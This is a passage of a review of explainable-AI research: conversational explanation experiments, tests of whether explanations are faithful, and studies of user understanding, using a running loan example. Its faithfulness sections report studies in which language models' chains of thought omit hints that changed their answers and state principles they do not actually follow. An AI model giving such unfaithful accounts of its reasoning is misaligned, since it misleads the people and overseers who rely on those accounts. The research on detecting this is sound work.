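People who work with explanations like the idea of a dialogue. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who regularly used explanation methods. Nearly all of them, 24 or 25 of the 26 depending on the question, wanted to be able to converse with a model. Many imagined questioning it as they would question a colleague about a decision. Their most common requirements were:

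- not having to learn or write commands (24 of 26)
- being told how accurate an explanation is (24)
- follow-up questions that take account of the conversation so far (23)
- answers in real time (21)
- a system that picks the method of explanation itself (17).

These wishes come from people who were used to writing code to get an explanation, and three of the five researchers also worked on TalkToModel. The interviews are good evidence of what frustrates such users, but they cannot show whether a dialogue would improve their decisions.

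*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment on explanation through dialogue with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group got only the advice. The other groups could also explore explanations of it, through a dashboard or one of three kinds of chat. In the basic scripted chat, people chose their questions from buttons. A second version also steered them towards the factors behind their own first judgement. In the third, people typed freely, and a language model, GPT-4, ran the explanation methods and discussed the results.

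| Average | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with steering | Language-model chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a correct judgement when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Final decisions that were correct | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |

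All four kinds of explanation made people more likely to give up a correct judgement for a wrong one. In the scripted chat, people also accepted more of the good advice. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. On average, no group was as accurate as the AI system alone.

The language-model chat had the worst result in the first row, and its difference from the dashboard was statistically significant. Among the groups that received explanations, the chat's users were also the worst at naming the factors that had most influenced the AI system. Invented answers are an unlikely cause, because the chat ran the same explanation methods as the dashboard. He and colleagues suspect that a fluent conversation makes people think they understand the system better than they do.

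The results in the first row call for some caution. The AI system was wrong in only three of the ten cases, so each participant had at most three chances to keep a correct judgement when the system advised otherwise. He and colleagues added the language-model group after registering their plan for the study. They claim in the abstract that people understood the system better with a chat than with a dashboard, but their tests showed no significant difference.

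*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit, in a smaller experiment. It asked 42 people to predict bicycle rentals with help from a model deliberately trained on too little data. Everyone saw charts of how each input affected the model's predictions. One group could question a chat assistant about the charts, and the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. The participants then took a test without either kind of help.

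| | Chat assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about how the model works, correct | 50% | 47% |
| Questions about where the model goes wrong, correct | 34% | 31% |
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result, but 42 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Participants also made only modest use of the help, so the results may partly reflect how little people ask when they don't have to.

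When Barbu and colleagues compared their system with a dashboard, they kept the results of only five of their ten participants, all with healthcare backgrounds. Four of the five correctly identified the factor that had contributed most to one patient's prediction when they used the chat. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most to the model overall. Dashboard users in the TalkToModel study also struggled with this kind of question. But one participant, when asked to describe the model that made the predictions, described the chat's language model. The three people interviewed afterwards all wanted a tool that combined the chat with the dashboard.

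These experiments conflict less than they seem to. People found facts about a model more easily when they could ask for them, as long as the system was available to answer. Studies that tested for better decisions or lasting knowledge found that dialogue had no clear advantage over a dashboard or a well-written page. A lender could therefore expect a chat to help the applicant find his debt limit, but has less reason to expect it to help a loan officer notice when the model is wrong.

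### Correcting a misreading

A dialogue designed to correct people produced better results. Xuan and colleagues first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning and showed them three kinds of explanation of a credit decision: a chart of attributions, a set of curves that each showed how the applicant's score would change if one input changed, and a list of the smallest changes that would improve the score.

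The participants mostly read correctly what each explanation showed. When a question went beyond what the explanation showed, they seldom noticed, and they made up a rule to get an answer. All nine judged an input's importance from the shape or size of its curve, which doesn't show importance. The applicant made a similar mistake earlier when he used one row of his table of points to work out a debt limit of 35 per cent.

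Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help, because people kept their first interpretation and took the other charts as confirmation. An ordinary chat that answered each question with a suitable explanation often failed too. One participant read the attributions and still believed that the inputs in the list of smallest changes were the most important. Nobody had told the participant that the list couldn't show which inputs mattered most.

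Xuan and colleagues built a chat interface that checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the person's question. If it can't, the chat explains why, then provides one that can. In a test, 316 people each studied either attributions or curves for two applicants. Some had only the explanation and a short note, some used the full chat, and others used a version that pointed out the explanation's limits but provided nothing further.

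Then, without the chat, everyone answered ten questions about new applicants. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the share of those six that people got right.

| Support during the learning phase | Attributions | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chat that points out the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chat that also provides the missing explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

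People with the full chat also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. Both chat groups spent about six minutes longer on the study than the group without a chat, which may account for some of their advantage. The extra time can't account for much of the gap between the two chat groups, which took about equally long.

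The large experiment did not include an ordinary chat, so the evidence that one would have worked less well comes from the nine interviews. The experiment also tested whether people knew the limits of an explanation, but not whether they made better decisions. Still, it is one of the few studies in which people retained something useful after the conversation, and the method is easy to copy. When the applicant asks whether everyone who owes more than 40 per cent gets refused, the system should tell him why the limit applies only to his case before giving him the figure for someone else.

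### What a dialogue needs

The system needs a memory of the conversation, including which statements are facts and which are only suppositions. It also needs a model of the user, which can be as simple as a list of the terms they have used correctly and the beliefs their questions reveal.

Live access to the explained model is the hardest requirement for some organisations to accept, because it can reveal more than they intend. The loan formula contains five numbers, and an applicant who knew its general form could work them all out from the scores for five well-chosen "what if" questions. A lender that wanted to keep the formula secret could answer only "approved" or "refused", but the applicant would then need many more questions to find out how close he was to approval.

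Explanation through dialogue depends on the person asking questions about the right things. In the study by Xuan and colleagues, everyone in the chat groups had to ask at least five questions about each sample applicant. About three-quarters of their questions went beyond what the explanation they were shown could answer. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026), which studied people learning from a language model rather than about one, found that extended dialogue was productive only for people able to make use of it.

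Several of these systems suggest questions, which can help someone who doesn't know where to begin. But the applicant may never ask about something he doesn't know exists. If the missed payment is his bank's mistake, his most useful question is whether the lender's record of his payments is right. He will think of it only if he knows that the lender counted a missed payment, so the system should tell him that before he asks anything.

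## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The loan formula is the whole decision process, so a lender that uses it can check any refusal letter against it. If the lender uses a language model instead, it has nothing comparable to check the letter against. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) calls this a fundamental challenge, because a model's real reasoning may be extremely complex and hard to determine.

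Researchers therefore test whether an explanation has the consequences a faithful one should have. If a letter gives the true reason for a decision, changing the facts it cites should affect the decision, and someone who has read it should be better at predicting how the model would treat a similar applicant. Failing such a test usually counts against an explanation, but passing is weaker evidence in its favor because a false explanation can have some of the same consequences. The simplest tests only require running the model again, while the most demanding require access to its weights.

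### Changing the inputs that the explanation cites

The simplest test is to change an input that the explanation mentions and run the model again. Changing "rents" to "owns" leaves the applicant's score at −0.6, while setting his missed payments to zero raises it to 1.4. The missed payment therefore affected the decision, but the fact that he rents didn't.

Researchers who study highlighted words use two measures based on this idea. *ERASER* (2019), a collection of test data for such explanations, is a standard reference for both:

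comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without E)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(E alone)

Here x is the whole input, E is the part that the explanation cites, and p is the model's confidence in its original output. Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the real reasons should make the model less confident. Sufficiency, despite its name, should be close to zero, because the model should be almost as confident with the real reasons alone as with the whole input.

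The loan formula gives a score instead of a confidence, so the rise in the applicant's score can be used in place of a fall in confidence that he should be refused. The formula also can't run with an input missing, so the lender has to replace each removed value with one from a baseline customer, here a homeowner with no debt, no missed payments and two years in the job.

| Reason cited | Comprehensiveness (replace the cited inputs) | Sufficiency (replace everything else) |
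|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 2.0 (score rises to 1.4) | 3.0 (score rises to 2.4) |
| Debt and missed payment | 4.0 (score rises to 3.4) | 0 (score stays at −0.6) |
| Renting | 0 (score stays at −0.6) | 4.0 (score rises to 3.4) |

The missed payment contributed to the refusal, but would not have led to one without the debt. An explanation that cites both the missed payment and the debt does well on both measures, while one that cites the rent fails both.

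A good result shows that the output depends on the cited inputs, at least relative to the chosen baseline. If the baseline customer had seven years in the job, keeping only the applicant's debt and missed payment would give a score of 0.4, and those two reasons would no longer be enough for a refusal. The measures also don't test what the explanation says about the inputs. The lender's first two letters both cite debt and the missed payment, so they get identical scores, although only one mentions the joint effect that decided the case.

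Tests on text usually delete or mask words, and the output may change only because the sentence is broken. Sun describes several refinements, such as weakening a word's internal representation instead of deleting the word, or averaging the effect over different amounts of removed text. She still treats the measures as specific diagnostic tests and recommends using them alongside others.

A language model can also propose the change itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models' own edits to an input changed their predictions. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate, controlling for dataset, model family and prompt. Testing the edit in this way is a useful check on advice such as "cut your debts to 40 per cent of income". But a capable model may succeed partly because it can identify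 which edits change the correct answer. Turning a positive film review into a negative one would change the prediction of almost any competent classifier, so a model need not use information about its own process to produce a successful edit.

### Adding an influence and looking for a mention

In a second kind of test, the experimenter adds something to the input. If the addition changes the output, the experimenter can check whether the explanation mentions it.

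Siegel and colleagues describe a version of the test in which a program inserts a random adjective or adverb. In one example, a model had to classify whether the statement that four horses were pulling a carriage contradicted the statement that the horses were scrawny. After the program inserted "joyous" to describe the horses, the model strongly favoured a contradiction. Its explanation was that the horses were joyous and so not scrawny, which passes the test.

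The original test counts how often an explanation omits an inserted word that changed the prediction. A model could get a perfect score by repeating its whole input as the explanation. The test also excludes any shift in probability that doesn't change the top answer, so it may leave out a rise from 1 to 49 per cent but fully count a rise from 49 to 51 per cent.

They therefore measured the size of each shift and checked whether explanations mentioned influential words more often than unimportant ones:

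TVD = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

r = Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)(Mᵢ − M̄) / √[Σ (Iᵢ − Ī)² × Σ (Mᵢ − M̄)²]

P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of answer a before and after the insertion. The total variation distance (TVD) adds up the changes in these probabilities, and Iᵢ is the TVD for insertion i. Mᵢ is 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted word and 0 otherwise, and the bars mark averages. The correlation r is 0 if mentions are unrelated to influence. An explanation that repeats the whole input no longer scores well.

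The two scoring methods can rank explanations in opposite orders. These are the results for Llama 2 70B, an old model by now, when it explained its answers after giving them:

| Task | Influential words omitted (lower is better) | Correlation r (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two sentences | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Common-sense questions | 24.1% | 0.083 |

The explanations of the common-sense answers omitted fewer influential words, but mostly because they repeated much of the question. Readers could infer almost nothing about whether a word had mattered from seeing it mentioned. Even a high correlation would not fully establish that the explanations are faithful, because the program only checks whether the word appears and would accept a nonsensical sentence that contained it.

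Tests that plant hints are better known than tests that insert words. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added cues to questions, such as a suggested answer. When a cue changed the model's answer, they checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged the cue. They argued that chains of thought could be systematically unfaithful, because a model could settle on an answer and then write a plausible justification for it. The models they tested are now several generations old, but most later claims about unfaithful chains of thought rely on the same kind of test.

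*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering mentioned hints that had influenced them. The models often left these hints out. The researchers still considered the written reasoning useful for spotting unwanted behaviour, but warned against relying on it alone. Other work found that reasoning models acknowledged hints more often than ordinary models did, so training models to reason may have reduced the problem without removing it.

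Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an omission can make an explanation incomplete without making it unfaithful. They repeated the experiment on three small models with three kinds of hint: a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, a label in the question's hidden formatting, and black squares beside the suggested option. At least 80 per cent of the chains of thought that followed a hint did not mention it.

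They then generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses would mention the hint:

faithful@k = average of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

For each question, n is the number of responses that switched to the suggested answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With the professor's hint, the chance rose to nearly 90 per cent at k = 16 for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two models. With the black squares and the hidden label, extra attempts made little difference for any model.

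The result shows that some omissions depend on which response a model happens to produce. But someone who receives only one explanation may get one that leaves out the deciding factor. For example, if only one letter in sixteen disclosed that factor, most applicants wouldn't learn it from theirs. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and their evidence gives little reason to excuse the omissions for the other two hints.

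Passing a hint test shows that the model reported one known influence in one case. The rest of its explanation may still be wrong. The test is also becoming harder to use, because it only applies when a hint changes the answer, and hints change newer models' answers less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* cites Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no viable dedicated evaluations of whether the model's reasoning was faithful.

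### Predicting the model on new inputs

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* presents a test designed to still work on strong models. It turns real records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, including whether an employee will soon leave a company, whether a patient has heart disease, and which people a self-driving car should save. It pairs each record with another real one that differs in at most two features, giving 7,000 pairs.

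Each of 18 language models answered the first question of a pair and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted how it would answer the second question, once without its explanation and once with it. The researchers calculated the normalised simulatability gain:

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

A_with and A_without are the shares of correct predictions with and without the explanation. If the predictors got 80 per cent right without it and 85 per cent right with it, the NSG would be 0.05 / 0.20, or 25 per cent, meaning that the explanation removed a quarter of their errors. A negative NSG means that the predictors did worse with the explanation than without it.

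Changing two features at once improves on tests that change only one, because it can expose an explanation that is right about each feature individually but wrong about their combined effect. Using real records also avoids implausible cases, such as the medically inconsistent patients that one earlier method generated.

Explanations from all 18 models helped on average. The NSG ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, so the best explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. The benefit also varied by subject, averaging 42.8 per cent for predicting diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for the moral dilemmas. Some models' explanations gave no measurable help on particular datasets.

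Some explanations were much worse than the averages suggest. An explanation counted as highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The reported rate was about 15 per cent for small models and 7 per cent for the frontier models of the time. The two smallest models listed had rates of 15.1 and 12.9 per cent, and the others ranged from 5.8 to 8.8 per cent. If a rate of 7 per cent carried over to refusal letters, about 70 in every 1,000 would mislead readers about how the lender would treat a similar applicant.

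GPT-5.2 gave one of these explanations in a scenario where four men would die if the car drove straight on and four women would die if it swerved. The model chose to drive on and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. A reader would have assumed that the stated principle applied regardless of who was in the road.

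Only part of the shortfall arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, which no explanation could predict. The researchers estimated that, given this variation, the highest possible NSG was 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B, which achieved 35.6 per cent, and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, which achieved 34.9 per cent.

This is good evidence that self-explanations tell people something about how a model will behave. It is harder to establish whether they describe how the model reached its answer. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, distinguishes between predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. The paper is about language models' accounts of human decisions, so it applies to their accounts of their own decisions only by analogy. Wang considers reasoning text that helps with prediction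 the strongest of the usual kinds of evidence, but still not enough, because a system that first predicted a choice and then made up a sensible story about it might do just as well. Researchers who claim to have an explanation should say exactly what it is meant to explain and show that such a system would fail the same test.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a comparison close to the one Wang asks for. The researchers replaced each self-explanation with one from a different family's model that gave the same answer. The table shows the resulting NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

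| Model family | With its own explanations | With another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations did better than those from outside models in every family, even when the outside models were stronger. The researchers conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But the outside models' explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, although those models had no access to the process they were explaining. Most of the NSG could therefore come from sensible reasoning about the question, and only the remaining tenth or so is evidence of self-knowledge. This doesn't show that the explanations were false, because an outside model can guess the true reason.

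Another experiment also casts doubt on this self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour, then trained each model on the same data about the other. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. Both findings could be right. A model may predict its own behaviour better than a second model that hasn't been trained on that behaviour, but the second model can catch up with training.

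Karvonen and colleagues also looked for behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, 26 of 30 responses from Gemma 3 27B gave the range of numbers produced by a piece of code as 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. When the researchers' system renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the old names had evidently caused it.

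The researchers turned thousands of such investigations into a prediction test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and estimated whether a proposed edit would change the model's behaviour. It did no better when also given activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders, which all read the model's activations. The autoencoders' descriptions usually contained both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

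The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests where researchers trained a hidden habit into a model. Those habits stand out because they introduce ideas that are absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural mistake is usually already in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues did not let the tools alter anything inside the model, so their result is not evidence against methods that do. In these cases a lender could also run the edited prompt instead of using an explanation. The tools matter most for questions that nobody can answer by running an edited prompt, such as whether a model suspected that it was being tested.

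### Intervening on the model's steps

The remaining tests change something between the input and the output. The easiest step to change is the written chain of thought. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, use four ways of doing this:

- cut the text off early and ask for an answer
- insert a mistake into one step and let the model continue
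- reword the first part without changing its meaning
- replace the whole text with meaningless symbols, such as dots.

If the model relies on its written reasoning, it should become less confident in its original answer in every case except the rewording. Suppose it works through the lender's formula and writes that the applicant has one missed payment, and an experimenter changes this to none. If the model then finishes the sum and approves a loan it would otherwise have refused, its decision depends on what it wrote.

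A pass shows that the answer depends on the text, but the text can influence the answer and still omit something important. A failure is also ambiguous, because the question may have been easy enough for the model to answer without the text, even though the text correctly described its usual method.

Another test goes into the weights. Researchers train the model to forget the knowledge behind one written step, then check whether its answer changes when it responds without a chain of thought. Sun and colleagues score a chain of thought by the share of its steps that pass:

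score = (number of steps whose removal changes the answer) / (total number of steps)

The test is slow. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) reports that testing a single explanation takes about 25 minutes with a model of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Making a model forget only one thing is also difficult. Sun's thesis cites a study in which making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text also changed the scores substantially, so a changed answer may come from general damage to the model.

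Researchers with access to the activations can change the intermediate values directly, as they did to change Claude's answer from Austin to Sacramento. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* uses a related test, intervening on features shared by the written reasoning and the answer. If the answer changes, this is evidence that a concept in the explanation also helped produce the answer.

This test comes closest to the process itself, but a network can have several routes to the same answer. In the loan formula, someone with two years in the job, debts of 90 per cent of income and four missed payments scores −11.4. Removing only the missed payments would raise the score to −0.2, and removing only the debt would raise it to −0.6, so the loan would be refused in either case. An experimenter who looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. *The Dead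 Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same problem in neural networks, where disabling one component may have no visible effect because others compensate. Several incompatible accounts of the process can then fit the same experiments.

The paper takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it made many comparisons without correcting for the chance that some would look meaningful by accident.

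Interpretability methods can also find structure where there is none. In one experiment, researchers fed 300 sentences from film reviews into a language model whose weights they had set at random, so it had learned nothing. Some of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations could tell positive from negative reviews to some extent. The activations contained some information about the words, which the classifier learned to use, but the network itself had no method for judging sentiment. Other researchers have obtained plausible attributions, features and circuits from random networks too.

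A statistical correction removes the accidental correlations. For the harder cases, the paper recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with randomised weights and reporting only what it finds in the real network beyond what it finds in the copy. An engineer who finds a "risky borrower" feature in the lender's language model should therefore check whether she can find an equally convincing one in a randomised copy. She also has to show that the real model uses the feature in its decisions.

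### When the tests disagree

These tests often disagree about which explanations are faithful, which suggests that they don't all measure the same thing. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two measures on explanations of common-sense answers from four language models. The two measures gave opposite results in 48 per cent of cases on average, about as often as two coin tosses differ.

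Zaman and Srivastava found another example in chains of thought that did not mention a hint. They replaced some of these texts with dots and made the models unlearn steps from others. For one of the three models, Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the texts they could check passed the unlearning test. Gemma 3 4B did relatively well on the dots test and badly on the unlearning test. Whether a model counts as faithful can depend on which test the experimenter chooses.

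The test proposed in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* correlated only weakly with earlier ones, at about 0.10 with tests that alter the text and 0.25 with unlearning. The comparison covered one model and one dataset. The paper presents the low correlations as a sign that its test captures something new, but they would also be low if one of the tests were mostly noise.

Sun and colleagues trained models to do well on one faithfulness test and checked their scores on the others. When they trained on a test that corrupts the chain of thought in one way, the score on a test that corrupts it in another way improved in 45 of 72 cases on one dataset and 51 of 72 on a second. The tests evidently have something in common, but a developer could raise one score without improving the others.

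Researchers have also evaluated the faithfulness tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defined a test's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), comprehensiveness and sufficiency were best at distinguishing real attributions from random ones. This is a fairly easy task, because a random explanation rarely looks like a plausible alternative.

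In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) tested faithfulness metrics on pairs of models that gave the same answer for different reasons. They altered one copy of a model to treat Berlin as the capital of France and another to treat London as the capital. Both copies should say no when asked whether Paris is the capital. For the first copy, an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful and one that mentions London isn't, so a working metric should score the Berlin explanation higher.

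They tried seven tests, including the inserted words, the four ways of corrupting a chain of thought and an older form of simulatability. All seven often did no better than chance, though tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. In the main experiments, the researchers altered the models by putting the false facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves. The tests might therefore do better on explanations that models produce naturally. Even so, if a test fails to distinguish Berlin from London in these experiments, other evidence is needed before anyone relies on its score.

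Because of these disagreements, the test should fit the claim that someone wants to check. If the applicant's letter gives his rent as the reason for the decision, changing only the rent and rerunning the model tests that claim directly. The auditor, who wants to know how the lender treats similar people, learns more from a prediction test. An engineer who wants to repair a fault inside a network needs to intervene on its internal steps.

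A prediction test also needs a control. Suppose the lender finds that its letters help readers predict decisions about similar applicants. It could then swap the letters between people who got the same decision and repeat the test. If readers predicted just as well with someone else's letter, they would be learning from the letters how the lender decides in general, not why it refused that applicant.

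## Testing whether the person has understood

The applicant can misunderstand a completely faithful letter. He may even say he understands it, because he doesn't know what he has missed. A lender that wants to know whether applicants understand its letters has to choose its questions carefully.

### Four results that questionnaires mix up

A person may be satisfied with an explanation, trust the system enough to rely on it, and feel that they understand how it reached its output, yet still be unable to use the explanation. Being able to use it means correctly answering questions or making decisions that they would have got wrong without it. Only this ability shows that the explanation was comprehensible, and measuring it requires questions with right and wrong answers.

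People don't necessarily prefer the explanations they understand best. Stumpf's lecture slides, *Explainable AI*, summarise a 2009 study in which she and her colleagues compared three styles of explanation. In the loan case, a rule explanation might say that the lender refuses anyone who owes half their income and has missed a payment. A keyword explanation would list the entries on his form that counted for or against him, and a similarity explanation would show him an earlier customer like him. People in the study understood rules best. They also did well with keywords, except when a negative weight referred to something absent, but had serious trouble with similarity. Even so, no style was a clear favourite. The slides give no figures for these differences, so they support the ranking but don't show how large the gaps were.

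A person's confidence is also a poor guide to whether they have understood. In a preliminary study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 16 people answered questions with help from ChatGPT. When its first answer was wrong, they ended up agreeing with it in 9 of 13 cases, with an average confidence of 6.15 out of 7. When they agreed with a right answer, their average confidence was 5.97. They evidently felt no less sure when they were wrong, though the sample is tiny and the version of ChatGPT dates from 2024.

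In the main experiment, the researchers separately recorded whether a participant agreed with the language model, whether the participant's answer was correct, how confident the participant felt and how good the justification seemed. They also asked whether the participant wanted to ask a follow-up question, partly as a sign of dissatisfaction. The model's answers were wrong half the time, so a participant could agree with it and still be wrong.

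### Three tasks for the applicant

**Predicting a new decision.** After the applicant has read his letter, the lender describes a customer who differs from him in one respect and asks him to predict the model's decision. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* gave a similar task to other models, to test the explanations rather than a person's understanding.

| Change to the applicant's details | Score | Decision |
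|---|---|---|
| No missed payments | 1.4 | Approval |
| No debt | 2.4 | Approval |
| Two missed payments | −2.6 | Refusal |
| Owns his home instead of renting | −0.6 | Refusal |

The letter that cites his debt and missed payment together gives a reader some basis for getting all four right. A reader of the letter that cites renting would probably get only the third. The even split matters because people tend to assume that a model will repeat its original answer. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that language models' explanations of their own answers reduced this tendency and helped people predict the models' answers to altered questions. How much they helped depended on how the researchers altered the questions, so the lender should choose its cases before it sees any results.

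**Naming a change that would alter the decision.** The applicant says what would have got him the loan, and the lender runs the formula to check. Cutting his debts to 35 per cent of income would work, but 45 per cent would not be enough. If his letter gives reasons but no numbers, he can't be expected to find the limit, so the lender could instead ask him which change would help, offering a choice of halving his debts (the right answer), buying a home or proving that he missed the payment because he was in hospital.

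A lender can test whether the person can spot an error by showing them several decisions together with the customers' bank records. In half of the decisions, the lender has counted a payment as missed when the customer made it on time. Someone who disputed every decision would catch every error, so the lender must also count how many correct decisions the person disputes.

The applicant should keep his letter during all three tasks, since he would have it at home. A loan officer being tested on what she remembers from training should not have the explanation in front of her.

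### What a control group adds

Suppose that people who read the letter get 75 per cent of their predictions right, while a second group, who know only that the lender refused the applicant, get 70 per cent right from common sense. The letter has added only 5 percentage points. The lender should assign people to the two groups at random. A third group could get a letter saying only that the lender had "assessed the application against its criteria", to show whether receiving any letter at all has an effect.

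Stumpf describes a controlled experiment in which 77 people had half an hour to train a program to sort messages about hockey from messages about baseball. Forty used a version that explained its sorting, and 37 used a version that didn't. The first group scored 15.8 on a measure of how well they understood the program, against 10.4 for the second. Their programs were also more accurate, at 85 per cent against 77 per cent. But the first version also gave people extra ways to correct the program, so the explanations may not account for all of the improvement.

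In an experiment that Stumpf's slides reproduce, Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, showed 27 graduate students a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies. They asked the students the same questions before and after showing them which parts of the pictures it had used. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. There was no control group, so some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. Still, a rise that large is good evidence that explanations can expose a fault, at least to people who have studied machine learning and know they are looking for one.

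### The house-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known tests of whether people can use a readable model. In four experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model was a simple sum, like the lender's formula without its interaction term, that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

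The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Two groups saw the model's formula, and two saw only its inputs and prediction. In each pair, one group had a model with two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) and the other had a model with eight. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about every apartment, and the researchers adjusted the two models to give the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments. Differences between the four groups with a model therefore came from how the researchers presented it.

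Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of the next twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. The 2021 version of the paper gives these average errors for the first ten of the twelve, which were ordinary apartments.

| Group | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Error in estimating the real price |
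|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, formula shown | $132,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula shown | $261,000 | $248,000 |
| Two inputs, formula hidden | $206,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight inputs, formula hidden | $239,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | | $331,000 |

Seeing the short formula helped people predict the model's output, as the researchers had expected. The group that saw the long formula made larger errors than the groups that saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment.

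Understanding the model better did not make people better at using it. Having a model greatly improved their price estimates, but seeing the formula did not improve them further. All four groups would have done better on average by copying the model's prediction. People who saw the short formula reported slightly more confidence in the model than people with the hidden eight-input version, but they followed it no more closely. The difference in confidence did not reappear in the second experiment.

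The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake by the model. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, and the other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model priced both too high because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. The formula showed the cause of the mistake, but people who could see it stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented apartment than people who couldn't, and their estimates for the real apartment were further from the true price. People with no model estimated the real apartment's price more accurately than people with one.

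The second experiment, with 750 new participants, cut prices to a tenth in case Manhattan's had confused people. The results were much the same.

In the third, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they learned that there was a model, then had a chance to revise. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model:

weight of advice = |e₂ − e₁| / |p − e₁|

Here e₁ is the person's first estimate, e₂ is the revised one and p is the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of 0.5. People gave no more weight to the short, visible formula than to the long, hidden one. But this time, those who could see a formula were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

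Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that making their own estimates first had made them look at the apartment properly. They tested this on another 800 people by telling half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't told, those who saw the formula again did worse on the unusual apartments than those who didn't see it. The warning essentially eliminated this difference. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because such a warning would help people notice an unusual layout whatever had made them miss it.

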